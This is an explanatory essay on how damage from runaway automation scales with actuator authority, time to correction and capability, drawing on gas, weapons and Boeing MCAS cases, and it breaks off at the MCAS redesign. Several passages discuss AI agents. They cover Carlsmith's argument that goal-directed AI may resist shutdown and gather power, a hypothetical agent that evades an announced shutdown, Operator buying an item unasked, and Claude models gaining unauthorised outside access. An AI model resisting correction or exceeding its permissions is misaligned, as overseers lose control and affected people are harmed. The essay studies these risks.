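# How the harm from persistent automation scales with authority and with capability

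## What authority, capability and persistence mean, and the claim that links them

Automatic control uses machinery to keep a quantity at a target without a person approving each step. A device measures the quantity, compares it with the target, acts, and measures again. Furnaces, gas networks and aircraft depend on this cycle. AI agents, programs that use a language model and software tools to carry out a task over many steps, run a similar cycle. When such a system goes wrong, it usually keeps acting until something stops it, and it may undo people's attempts to fix the problem. The amount of harm depends on what the system controls and, for some systems, on how well it can plan. Safety engineers have mostly written about what systems control, and AI theorists about how well they plan.

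### A thermostat with a bad reading

A heating thermostat is about the simplest example. The sensor, a thermometer, measures the air temperature. If the dial is set to 20°C, a rule turns the furnace on when the reading is below 20°C and off otherwise. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois call this rule a control law, meaning a mapping from sensor signals to actuator signals. The furnace is the actuator, the part that changes the world. It warms the air, which changes the next reading, and the cycle repeats. The feedback is the return path through the room from the furnace to the thermometer. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the companion site to a control textbook, defines feedback as a connection in which each of two or more systems influences the others. It also lists a drawback, which is that sensor errors affect the behaviour of the whole system.

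Suppose the thermometer sits on a cold windowsill and reads 15°C while the rest of the room is at 26°C. The dial is set to 20, so the furnace runs. Someone in the room turns the dial down to 17, but the furnace keeps running because 15 is still below 17. So they open the window. Cold air lowers the reading to 10, and now even a setting of 12 would keep the furnace on. The rule only compares the reading with the setting, and neither number represents a person, though the result looks like stubbornness to someone in the room. Cutting the power stops the furnace at once, and no part of the loop can anticipate or respond to that.

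The same fault on a larger scale set fire to parts of three Massachusetts towns on 13 September 2018. NTSB's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), the accident report of the US transport safety agency, describes regulators that reduced gas pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch to about 0.5 before the gas reached people's homes. Each regulator had a sensing line that fed back the pressure in the main, and it opened wider when that pressure fell. That afternoon, a crew shut off an old cast-iron main that it was replacing, but the sensing lines of a regulator station half a mile away still ran to it. As the pressure in the old main fell, the regulators opened. This could not raise the pressure in a disconnected main, so they kept opening until they were fully open. The station's backup regulator had its sensing line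 connected to the same main. The fires and explosions killed one person, sent 22 to hospital and damaged 131 buildings.

### Authority and capability

Authority is the range of effects a system can bring about through its actuators and permissions. The thermostat has authority over one furnace, while the regulators had authority over a whole district's gas supply. Aircraft engineers use the word more narrowly, and the textbook *Flight Control Systems* defines an authority limit as the largest permissible amplitude of a signal or physical parameter, such as how far a control surface may move. They also take more precautions where authority is greater. According to Leeham News' *Bjorn's Corner*, an aviation column, a yaw damper (which steadies the aircraft's nose from side to side) needs little redundancy, while the pitch controls have so much authority that a dire fault must not occur in the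 lifetime of the entire fleet. Limiting each movement does not necessarily limit the total movement, as happened with Boeing's MCAS software.

For AI systems, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, divide roughly the same idea into affordances and permissions. Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, and permissions are its authorisations to use them. A system might be able to open a social media site and read posts, yet lack permission to publish any. The distinction matters because a limit on permission that exists only as an instruction does not physically prevent the system from acting. They cite a case in which a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option, and it bought the item without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to seek consent first.

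Delegated authority is authority that someone gave the system, and acquired authority is authority that nobody gave it. An agent that reads a mailbox its user connected is using delegated authority. If it finds a password in that mailbox and logs in to the payroll system, it has acquired some more. (Operator falls awkwardly between the two, since it had the means to pay but not leave to use them unasked.)

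Capability is how well a system finds and carries out actions that achieve a result, including in situations its designers did not foresee. A chess program that wins from a position no programmer had considered shows capability, though only at chess.

A machine can have a lot of authority and little capability, or the reverse. People conflate the two, probably because they tend to rise together in human careers. The gas regulator had one rule and could not detect that its reading had become meaningless, but it could still burn down houses. A language model that can find serious flaws in banking software is very capable, but it controls nothing if it runs on a computer with no network connection and nobody reads its output. Stix and colleagues note, for the case of email, that a system without access to the infrastructure cannot exercise the capability. Connecting the computer to a network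 would immediately give the model far more authority without changing its capability.

Capability is distinct from authority, but enough of it may be a way to gain authority. A system's text output can affect the world through the people who read it, and Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting further affordances and permissions.

### Time to correction and foresight

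Time to correction is the interval between the start of a failure and the moment an operator or safeguard ends it. In the Merrimack Valley, the gas pressure began to climb at 3:57 p.m. Alarms began reaching a control room in Ohio at 4:04, but the equipment there could only monitor the network, so the controller had to telephone. At about 4:30, a technician at the station heard a large flow of gas, turned the regulators down and isolated them. The time to correction was therefore a little over half an hour. Harm can continue after the correction. At 5:19, according to the NTSB, company staff still measured 2.5 pounds per square inch at one home, about five times the normal pressure.

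Much depends on whether and when a person can intervene. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) distinguishes machines that stop and wait for approval after each task, machines that carry on unless a supervisor intervenes, and machines that nobody can observe and correct in time. A household thermostat is in the last group while the family is away. Connecting it to a phone moves it into the supervised group, at least while somebody is looking at the phone. A nominal supervisor can have very little control. Scharre calls a steering wheel "merely the illusion of control" for an inattentive passenger in a self-driving car at highway speed.

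Foresight is how far ahead a system predicts consequences and uses those predictions in its present choice. It comes in degrees, and even simple devices have some. FBSwiki describes a common type of controller with a term that extrapolates the present error a short way into the future, so that it can ease off before overshooting. A route planner that avoids a road because it will be congested in an hour has more foresight. The subject of the predictions matters as well as their range. A program can look many moves ahead on a Go board but have no way to represent that someone might switch it off.

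### Two kinds of persistence

Mechanical persistence occurs when a system keeps acting against an operator because a fixed rule keeps firing, as when a furnace keeps running after someone opens a window. The system has no representation of the operator or of being stopped. Objective-driven resistance occurs when a system avoids or undoes correction because correction would make it achieve less of its objective. For example, a scheduling agent might read that an administrator will stop its server in an hour, and move its job to another machine so that the schedule still gets finished.

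The difference between them is planning. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, counts a system as an agentic planner if it uses some model of the world to form plans that serve its objectives, and then carries them out. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill do not qualify. Carlsmith prefers the word "planning" partly because people readily say that a thermostat is "trying" to keep the house warm. People also describe accidents in this loose way. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but is not trying to avoid the clean-up.

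A single episode may not reveal which kind of persistence was at work. If a log shows that an operator lowered a setting and the system then raised it again, either kind could have produced it. The timing of the system's response is more informative. If a shutdown is announced for noon, a thermostat won't respond to the announcement at eleven, because its temperature reading hasn't changed, but a planner whose model includes the shutdown can act in advance.

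### The claim in two parts

With these terms the central claim can be put as follows:

- The damage claim: authority, running time and surroundings fix the worst damage a feedback loop can do, however crude or clever its logic.
- The resistance claim: a system that pursues an objective has a reason to get round correction, and its resistance grows with its capability and foresight. Its authority may grow with them.

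The damage claim comes from engineering and weapons safety. Scharre defines damage potential as the damage a failing autonomous system could do before a human operator could take corrective action. It depends on the task, the environment and the time to correction. For weapons, it also depends on the speed of engagement, the amount of ammunition and the geographic reach. An intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of ordnance has a far higher damage potential than a quadcopter with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous. Scharre does not include the sophistication of the software among these factors. In Scharre's account, operators find it harder to predict when a complex system will fail, but this affects how likely a failure is rather than how much damage the worst one could do.

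Engineers can turn this into a formal bound, and the gas accident shows why the bound should include the surroundings. The Massachusetts fault occurred in an old low-pressure network, where gas goes straight from the main to the appliances. In a high-pressure network, every customer has a separate regulator with overpressure protection, and the NTSB considers it highly unlikely that excess pressure in the main would affect many customers at once. The same station failure there, lasting the same half hour, would probably do much less harm.

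The resistance claim comes from the theory of goal-directed agents. Its core argument, which Carlsmith credits to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, is that continued existence and additional resources help with almost any objective, so an agent able to see this has an incentive to protect its existence and gather resources. The agent needs foresight to account for a coming shutdown in its plans, and enough capability for a plan to avoid the shutdown to work. The argument shows that such an agent has a reason to resist, but not that it will. Carlsmith presents the link as an empirical hypothesis and allows that a strategic planner with a bad objective might never consider plans that involve gaining power.

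The two claims are linked because the damage claim treats authority and running time as fixed, while a capable agent may be able to change both. An agent that evades correction runs for longer, and one that acquires passwords, accounts or tools can reach more. Capability can therefore change the limit on damage, but only indirectly, through authority and running time. This argument is best read as a reconstruction from two literatures, since neither Scharre nor Carlsmith makes it in this combined form. Carlsmith comes close in remarking that harm from AI systems that do not seek power is "more easily limited by the power they already have".

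### Reckless agents that do not seek power

That remark leaves a question open. Where does an agent belong that pursues its task recklessly but does not want power?

Power-seeking means gaining or keeping resources and influence because they are useful for a wide range of later aims. An agent that finishes a sales forecast and quietly keeps its extra cloud accounts in case they are useful later is seeking power in a small way. Recklessness is willingness to take harmful or unauthorised actions in the narrow pursuit of an assigned task, as when a coding agent deletes a colleague's files to make room for the program it has to build. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used the term this way in a September 2026 assessment of four security incidents.

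Carlsmith gives an example of harm without power-seeking. An AI system runs an electrical grid for two towns, and a problem with its objectives leads it to supply only town A in certain storms. People in town B may suffer badly, but Carlsmith considers the system much less dangerous because it does not try to extend its control or stop operators from removing it. If it hacked into other computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, Carlsmith would call that power-seeking. Under the narrower definition, whether the hacking counted as power-seeking would depend on why the system took the computers and whether it kept them after the storm.

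A reckless agent can do this sort of hacking just to complete one task. The Claude models in the four incidents gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, yet Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. An agent can also have the skills for such hacking without any larger ambition. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview's greater ability in software engineering and cybersecurity makes it better at working around restrictions, but the company does not believe the model has dangerous coherent goals.

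The damage claim covers a reckless agent that stays within the authority people gave it, and the engineer's remedies apply: weaker actuators, faster correction and safer surroundings. But if the agent's authority grows with its skill as it works, those remedies depend on a limit that the agent can change, even though it has no interest in power and may not object to being switched off.

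## Why a runaway loop can do only as much damage as its actuators allow

Comparing a bomber with a quadcopter makes it plausible that a runaway loop can do only as much damage as its actuators allow, and control theory can provide a short proof. The proof uses the reachable set, which is all the states a system can bring about within a given time using the actions available to it.

### The bound, step by step

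Start with the state, written x, which lists every quantity that matters in the system and its surroundings. For a heated house, x might hold the air temperature, the wall temperature and the weather outside. The state changes at a rate

dx/dt = f(x, u)

where u is whatever the actuators are doing at that moment. The function f contains the physics, so insulation and open windows come in here. The action u must always lie in a permitted set U. A thermostat's U has only two members, furnace on and furnace off. Correction arrives at time T, and the system does nothing after that.

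Now take every possible schedule of permitted actions between time 0 and time T. From a given starting state, each schedule leads to one final state, and together these final states make up the reachable set at T. *Input Matrix Optimization for Desired Reachable Set Warping of Linear Systems* (2026) gives this standard definition. A system may also do its worst before T and then recover, so the states along the way have to count too. Let h(x) be the harm in state x, including harm that will still follow after correction, such as a leak that soaks into the floorboards overnight. The worst harm is then

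H(U, T) = the largest h(x) over every state reachable at any time up to T

A controller is a rule for choosing u from the available readings. All its choices must lie in U, so it can only produce a schedule already on the list, and the harm it does is at most H(U, T). A more capable controller may choose a schedule whose harm is much closer to H, or equal to it, but it cannot exceed H while U and T stay fixed. Adding actions to U or time to T lengthens the list, which can raise H but cannot lower it. An agent that gives itself new permissions enlarges U, so its bound has to be recalculated.

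Some very crude controllers accidentally do all the damage their actuators allow. If the worst thing a furnace can do is run continuously, a relay stuck in the "on" position is enough to cause it. The gas regulators in Massachusetts opened fully, so a saboteur could not have opened them further.

Capability matters more when causing the harm requires steering the system. *Input Matrix Optimization* notes that, if U is convex (any blend of two permitted actions is also permitted), a path that ends on the edge of the reachable set must have run along the edge the whole way. A controller heading for one of these extreme states therefore can't make up for an earlier mistake. The same mathematics gives the minimum time in which the system could bring about a particular disaster. If operators always correct the system sooner than that, no controller can cause that disaster.

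Security engineers use this reasoning against hackers. In *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, Hadizadeh Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017) model any attack that ends up changing the signal to the actuators, so they don't have to guess the attacker's method. Computing exactly which states an attack could reach within the actuators' physical limits is intractable, so they enclose those states in an ellipsoid, which may include some unreachable states but never omits a reachable one. Then they mark some states as dangerous, such as a pressure above a vessel's rating, and calculate tighter artificial limits on the actuators that keep the ellipsoid clear of those states.

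In a small example with two actuators, the physical limits on the squares of the two inputs are 8 and 10. Lowering these limits to 7.54 and 5.14 excludes the dangerous region and cuts the largest permitted inputs by about 3% and 28%. Limits of zero would be safer, but they would make the machine useless, so the aim is to find the loosest limits that exclude the region.

If nobody ever corrects the system, T has no end, and the surroundings determine whether H is finite. A furnace stuck on will heat a house until the walls lose heat as fast as the furnace supplies it, and then the temperature levels off. *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering* (2021) states that the reachable set of a linear system stays bounded forever if the inputs are bounded and the system settles down when left alone. Other systems drift further from balance on their own. Hadizadeh Kafash and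 colleagues point out that the reachable set of these systems is unbounded even with tight limits on the actuators. A boulder balanced on a hilltop is a rough equivalent, since a slight push is enough to send it all the way down. Weak actuators give little protection in such systems unless correction comes very early.

### A pump with a finite tank

Most practical cases need only a rougher bound. The damage is at most the harm rate multiplied by the time to correction, and also at most what the system could do by using up everything it has:

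H ≤ the smaller of r × T and M

Here r is the highest harm rate the system can achieve and M is the harm from its total stock of means.

Suppose a pump draws from a 6,000-litre tank at 50 litres a minute. Its float switch sticks, and the water runs into a storeroom until someone turns the pump off half an hour later. The table shows the harm, in litres spilled, when one factor changes at a time.

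| Case | Flow (litres/min) | Time to correction (min) | Tank (litres) | Most it can spill (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 30 | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| Stronger pump | 100 | 30 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Quicker correction | 50 | 10 | 6,000 | 500 |
| Nobody comes for ten hours | 50 | 600 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Bigger tank | 50 | 30 | 12,000 | 1,500 |
| Much smaller tank | 50 | 30 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
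| More capable controller | 50 | 30 | 6,000 | 1,500 |

The original tank would take two hours to empty, and someone arrives long before then, so the bigger tank makes no difference. For the same reason, a cautious owner who replaced the original with a 3,000-litre tank would not reduce the damage from a half-hour failure. It is worth finding out which limit determines the damage before spending money on changing another.

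The last row needs a qualification because a litre does more harm in some places than in others. Suppose the pump can feed two hoses, and each litre does $10 of damage in the storeroom and none in the garden. If a jammed valve splits the 1,500 litres pumped in half an hour evenly between them, the damage is $7,500. A saboteur who sends all the water to the storeroom causes $15,000 of damage, and even a more ingenious one couldn't cause more with the same amount of water. The rate r must therefore be the worst available rate, not the typical one.

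The surroundings can also lower the total. If the harm comes from standing water and a floor drain removes 20 litres a minute, at most 900 litres will be standing in the storeroom after half an hour.

### Scharre's account of damage potential

Scharre identifies much the same factors in the damage potential of weapons. Two of them are inherent hazard, which combines the task and its environment, and magazine depth, which is the ammunition supply. The others are the time to corrective action, the speed of engagements and the geographic reach.

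Inherent hazard is higher for a weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs than for one that fires a taser, and higher for a self-driving car in a crowded street than for the same car on a closed track. In the pump example, inherent hazard corresponds to the damage per litre, speed of engagement to the flow rate, magazine depth to the size of the tank, and geographic reach to the rooms the hose can reach. Scharre gives no formula, but the factors can be combined by multiplying the harm per engagement by the number of engagements possible before correction or the number the magazine allows, whichever is smaller.

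The time to corrective action includes the time people need to work out what is wrong, because they can use an emergency stop button only once they know that it is needed and which one to press. Scharre's example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Several automatic safety systems came on within 13 seconds, and the operators responded quickly. But they took eight minutes to discover that someone had left an emergency cooling valve closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a pressure-release valve had stuck open. A repair tag was hiding one indicator light, and another light had failed.

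Scharre also compares four anti-radar weapons that could all use the same sensor and targeting algorithm. In each case the algorithm starts to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

The first weapon, the HARM missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. It can hit only one wrong object, if one is in its narrow field of view, and the operator can then stop firing more. The second, the Harpy, circles over a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dives into any radar it finds. It can also hit only one target, though the operator may be unable to recall it. The other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles. One needs approval for each strike from a person, who can halt it after the first mistake. The other needs no approval, may stay up for 8 to 24 hours, and could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran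 out of missiles.

The software is equally bad in all four, but the possible damage is very different. Like the HARM, the Harpy destroys at most one wrong target, yet Scharre gives it a higher damage potential because it is more likely to come across one. That is a point about probability. The Harpy still fits the worst-case bound, since the most harmful target it could hit in a two-and-a-half-hour flight is probably worse than the most harmful target in front of a HARM.

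All of this concerns a single weapon, and a fault in the software may make every identical copy fail together.

### Guns that fire by themselves

*Army of None*, a later book by Scharre, explains how a machine gun can run away without any software. When the gunner releases the trigger, a small metal catch called the sear stops the moving parts. If the sear is badly worn, it fails to hold them and the gun keeps firing until it runs out of ammunition. To stop it, the gunner has to break the ammunition belt while keeping the gun pointed somewhere safe.

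Breaking a runaway gun's ammunition belt lowers the limit on harm by leaving fewer rounds to fire, and controlling the aim lowers it by reducing the harm each bullet can do. A gun that fires ten rounds a second from a 200-round belt will stop by itself after 20 seconds, so breaking the belt after five seconds prevents about three-quarters of the shots.

*Army of None* describes a soldier at an outpost in Afghanistan who tried to take a light machine gun apart without unloading it. The sear came out with the pistol grip. The gun shot a line of holes across the far wall until someone broke the belt, and nobody died.

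The book also counts a South African accident of 12 October 2007 as a runaway gun. Eight twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, for a firing exercise at the army's training centre at Lohatla. In *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, defence minister Lekota (2007) told parliament that technicians had repaired a stoppage in the gun on the far right. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung completely to the left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots along the row of crews in under a second. The shots killed nine soldiers and injured 15.

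Published accounts differ on how much the gun fired. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), published the next day, described hundreds of shells and two emptied 250-round magazines, and reported 11 people injured. *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) gives the minister's figure of 15 to 20 shots and says they took an eighth of a second. That is hard to believe, because one barrel would have had to fire at least 120 rounds a second. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the same minister gave a figure of eight shells in two seconds. The gun probably fired between eight and 20 rounds. The official casualty figures are firmer, and the later reports repeat them.

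According to Lekota, a magazine holds 137 rounds, so even 20 shots would be about 15% of a full magazine. The gun in the accident therefore probably did not fire until it was empty, and magazine capacity did not limit the harm. Human supervision did not limit it either, since nobody can step in within a second or two. Explosive shells, a high rate of fire and a line of people 20 metres apart were enough to cause the harm.

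The crews were relying on a limit on where the guns could point. The guns were on their manual setting, in which the crew sights the gun on the target and clamps the barrel. As long as the clamp holds, the neighbouring crews are outside the reachable set, whatever goes wrong with the trigger. But that morning the barrel turned. The bound applies to the U that a machine actually has, which in this case was larger than the one the crews had planned for.

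The cause remains in dispute. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that the military inquiry found a broken mechanical connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa about an earlier pin failure in another country. According to Engelbrecht, the inquiry and the police ruled out both software and human negligence.

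Richard Young, an engineer who ran a defence electronics company, disagreed about negligence. He believed the gun lacked end-stops, which would have kept it within a set arc and cut its electrical and hydraulic power. Soon after the accident, he had told ITWeb that several faults were probably involved, including software, and described seeing a gun go out of control several times during trials in the 1990s. A later defence minister confirmed that the inquiry had completed its report, but Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* carries an opposition politician's demand that the minister publish it.

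The dispute over the cause matters a great deal for blame and repairs, but much less for the limit on how much damage the gun could do. A sheared pin, a software error or a malicious operator could each have swung the same gun through the same arc. A good end-stop, if stronger than the motor, would have stopped the gun in all three cases. In the trials Young described, the team tried to restrain the gun with a rope between two steel poles, but the gun knocked the poles down.

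### Four kinds of limit

An end-stop limits where a machine can point, while four other kinds of limit restrict how much it can do. They are easy to confuse because each can be described as "the system can only do a little".

An AI agent that buys office supplies with a company card could face three kinds of spending limit. The bank might refuse any single purchase above $100, which is a limit per command. This does not limit the total, because the agent can make a thousand purchases. A limit of $500 a day is a limit per unit of time, so the possible loss grows with every day that nobody checks the account. A prepaid card with $2,000 on it sets a cumulative limit. The company can lose no more than that even if nobody ever checks, although without a daily limit it could lose it all in one afternoon.

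The mathematical literature distinguishes between two kinds of limit on an input, and *Using SOS and Sublevel Set Volume Minimization for Estimation of Forward Reachable Sets* (2019) uses both. The first keeps the input within a fixed set at every instant, so the input can stay at its maximum for the whole period. The second keeps the integral of the input's square over the whole period below a fixed number, so the input can be very large for a moment if it is small the rest of the time. An engineer who calculates with the wrong kind of limit will get the wrong reachable set.

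The fourth kind of limit keeps the automation's actions within what the operator can counter. In the card example, it would hold if the company could cancel orders at least as fast as the agent placed them. Aircraft designers use this limit when they give an autopilot a limited-authority actuator, which can move a control surface through only part of its travel while the pilot commands the full range.

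Suppose the actuator can move the surface by 2 degrees in either direction and the pilot can move it by 20. If the actuator fails at full deflection, the pilot can cancel it with 2 degrees the other way and still has 18 to fly with. An actuator with 15 degrees of authority would leave only 5, which might not be enough in gusty weather. The 2-degree actuator is safe only because the pilot's range is much larger. If damage reduced that range to 3 degrees, the same actuator would become dangerous.

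This protection also depends on someone using it in time. If the failed actuator rolls the aircraft at 5 degrees a second and the pilot takes three seconds to respond, the aircraft banks 15 degrees before the recovery starts. That is a nuisance at cruising height but could be fatal just above a runway. The artificial limits of Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues prevent a system from reaching dangerous states even if nobody responds, but they also weaken the actuators all the time, including when the actuators are working properly.

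Small movements can also add up, as they did when Boeing's MCAS failed. If the 2-degree limit applies to each command, and each command starts from wherever the last one left the surface, ten commands in the same direction move it 20 degrees, which is the pilot's full range.

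## Boeing's MCAS: a small limit that repetition removed

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is part of the flight control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. US regulations require the control column to become harder to pull as the plane's angle increases, but the MAX's engines make it feel too light at steep angles close to a stall. MCAS restores the heavier feel by tilting part of the tail. It works only when a pilot is flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, and it should never act on an ordinary flight.

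MCAS tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The elevators are hinged to the back of the stabilizer, and the pilots move them with the control column. Pilots use the elevators for quick corrections and the stabilizer for lasting ones. To "trim" the stabilizer, they hold down a switch that runs an electric motor until the aircraft keeps its attitude without force on the column. MCAS runs the same motor. If the stabilizer is too far out of position, the elevators can't make up for it.

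### One cycle

Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a bad sensor. The MAX has two sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from the Indonesian accident investigators, found that the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one, most likely because a repair company had calibrated it wrongly. MCAS was using the left one. Once the crew had retracted the flaps, each cycle went like this:

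1. The reading was above the threshold for a high angle of attack, so MCAS ran the motor to push the nose down. FAA (2020), the US regulator's review of the aircraft, gives the rate as 0.27 degrees of stabilizer movement per second, up to a maximum of 2.5 degrees. A full movement therefore took a little over nine seconds.
2. The nose dropped and the pilot pulled back on the column. Normally this pull interrupts any nose-down trim from the motor. Boeing had disabled the interruption while MCAS was active, because MCAS has to work while a pilot is pulling.
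3. The pilot pressed the trim switch for nose-up. This overrode MCAS immediately and moved the stabilizer back for as long as the pilot held the switch.
4. The pilot let go, and MCAS reset.
5. Five seconds later the reading was still too high, so MCAS began another movement of up to 2.5 degrees, starting from wherever the stabilizer now was.

According to KNKT, the reset logic was based on the assumption that pilots would use the switch to return the aircraft completely to neutral trim. The software did not check whether they had.

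### Three ways to measure a small limit

Boeing originally limited each command to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after flight tests showed that the aircraft needed more help at low speeds, the company raised the limit at those speeds to 2.5 degrees. At high speeds, where a small movement of the tail has a larger effect, the maximum was 0.65 degrees.

Whether these movements are small depends on the range they are compared with. The stabilizer travels 17.1 degrees in total, but from level with the fuselage it can move only 4.2 degrees nose-down before it reaches a mechanical stop. The original limit is 14% of the nose-down travel, which is the comparison KNKT makes, and 3.5% of the total. The later limit of 2.5 degrees is 60% of the nose-down travel and 15% of the total. A statement that MCAS could use "about 15% of the travel" might therefore describe either limit.

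The danger depends on how far the stabilizer can move from its current position before it reaches the nose-down stop. Neither range quite measures this, because pilots rarely fly with the stabilizer exactly level. The cockpit indicator shows the distance in degrees, with zero at the stop. Shortly before Flight 610's final descent, it read 5.4, so a single command of 2.5 degrees could use up almost half of the remaining travel.

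### How many activations reach the stop

KNKT states that two cycles of 2.5 degrees "without correction" would have been enough to reach the stop. This is correct if the stabilizer starts level, because two cycles add up to 5 degrees and only 4.2 are available. From 5.4 degrees, it would take three cycles.

While the false reading persisted, however, MCAS reset only after a pilot used the trim switch. If the pilots had never touched the switch, MCAS would have made one movement and stopped. KNKT lists leaving the switch alone as one of three ways the crew could have recovered. "Without correction" must therefore mean that the pilots tapped the switch, which reset MCAS but reversed almost none of the movement.

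Between a tap and a full correction there are many possibilities. Suppose each activation moves the stabilizer by a degrees, the pilots then recover a fraction r of that movement, and the stop is D degrees from the starting position. Just after activation number n, the stabilizer has moved

a + (n − 1)(1 − r)a

and it reaches the stop when this is at least D. The table gives the number of activations needed, assuming that every movement runs to its full length.

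| Share of each movement recovered | 2.5 degrees each, 4.2 to the stop | 2.5 degrees each, 5.4 to the stop | 0.6 degrees each, 5.4 to the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none (a tap) | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Half | 3 | 4 | 17 |
| 80% | 5 | 7 | 41 |
| 90% | 8 | 13 | 81 |
| All | never | never | never |

The last column shows what the original limit would have done with the same reset. Because of the reset, a limit on each command acts like a limit on average speed. The original limit would therefore have given the pilots more time, but less than the difference between 0.6 and 2.5 suggests. If the pilots only tapped the switch, the motor would need 20 seconds to cover 5.4 degrees under either limit. With the larger limit, two five-second pauses would bring the time to reach the stop to about 30 seconds. With the smaller limit, eight pauses would bring it to about 60.

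The flight recorder of Flight 610 captured both extremes in the table. For several minutes the captain reversed nearly all of MCAS's movement. In one cycle, MCAS took the indicator from 6.19 down to 4.67, and the captain brought it back to 6.27. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who in most cycles pressed the switch for only a second or two at a time. Four activations took the indicator from 5.4 to 0.3 in under 50 seconds. By the recorded figures, the first officer reversed roughly a tenth of the movement. The pull on the column reached 103 pounds, against a regulatory limit of 75 for a short two-handed pull, but the aircraft still crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

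KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots between the final retraction of the flaps and the end of the recording. The automatic commands could add up without any one of them exceeding its limit.

### "Unlimited authority" and the hazard rating

AVweb's *MCAS Certification Flawed* quotes Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight controls engineer, as saying that MCAS had "full authority to move the stabilizer the full amount" and that nobody should have agreed to give it "unlimited authority". "Unlimited" is too strong if taken literally, because the mechanical stop still limited the stabilizer's total movement. Nothing else did, because the 2.5-degree limit applied only to each command and the reset allowed any number of commands.

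Long before the stop, MCAS could also trim the nose down further than the pilots could counter with the column. Investigators reproduced the fault in a Boeing simulator after the accident. Holding the aircraft level was possible after one full activation but took significant force. After two, with no nose-up trim in between, one participant called the column "too heavy".

Boeing's safety assessment considered this margin for one activation at a time. Aircraft makers classify possible failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the class determines how rare a failure must be and how thoroughly the maker must analyse it. A major failure significantly reduces safety margins or increases the crew's workload, and must happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A hazardous failure must be a hundred times rarer.

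In 2012 Boeing's pilots tested an unwanted MCAS movement of 0.6 degrees in a simulator, and the company rated the failure as major in normal flight. It kept that rating when it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees for low speeds, reasoning that the high-speed case had been more severe in the earlier tests and that the high-speed limit had hardly changed. KNKT's report contradicts itself about the new low-speed case. It states in one place that Boeing evaluated the full low-speed movement in the simulator and rated it as minor, and in another that Boeing never simulated 2.5 degrees.

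On either account, Boeing did not assess repeated activations in the simulator, so the contradiction matters less. Its engineers and test pilots had discussed repetition and decided that it was no worse than a single activation, because pilots would trim out each movement. This assumes that pilots always respond as in the bottom row of the table. If they do, repetition does no harm, whatever the limit. In every other row, both limits eventually fail unless someone stops the cycle.

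The assessment also assumed, following FAA guidance, that a crew would respond within three seconds, in which time MCAS moves the stabilizer only 0.81 degrees. The captain of Flight 610 pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, but did not use the trim switch until about ten seconds had passed, when the stabilizer had already finished moving. On the same aircraft's previous flight, which had the same fault, MCAS activated 12 times over three minutes and 40 seconds before the crew worked out that they should cut off the stabilizer motor.

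The pilots' delay is understandable. The emergency procedure for a runaway stabilizer describes continuous movement, but this stabilizer stopped whenever a pilot pressed the switch and then stayed still for five seconds. The false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's column throughout the flight, along with airspeed and altitude warnings. Boeing's simulator tests had included none of these warnings, and the pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. The NTSB later made seven recommendations to the FAA in a report on such assumptions and on how multiple alerts affect pilots.

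Boeing had calculated the worst case for one command and a few seconds. The actual system could issue dozens of commands over several minutes, so two terms of the damage bound, the set of possible actions and the time to correction, were much larger than the assessment allowed for.

Because the failure was rated major, Boeing did not need a fault tree, a diagram that traces how component failures could combine to cause an accident, and could rely on one sensor. KNKT estimated that the MAX fleet had suffered one sensor failure in about a million hours of sensor use, which is rare enough for a major failure but ten times too frequent for a hazardous one. That estimate is weak because it rests on a single failure. The wider 737 fleet had 25 false or genuine stall warnings around take-off in 240 million flight hours, mostly because of these sensors, which is close to the boundary for a hazardous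 failure. Even so, KNKT concluded that a more severe rating should have ruled out the single sensor.

According to KNKT, Boeing rated an MCAS failure as "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" in the wider operational range, which included tight turns. TIME, citing *The Seattle Times*, reported the "hazardous" rating, but the crew of Flight 610 met the fault in normal flight.

### What the redesign changed

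A second MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed in March 2019 after a similar sensor failure, killing 157 people. Authorities grounded the aircraft worldwide, and Boeing rewrote the software. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) made the new version mandatory. It requires three changes to MCAS that affect the bound in different ways.

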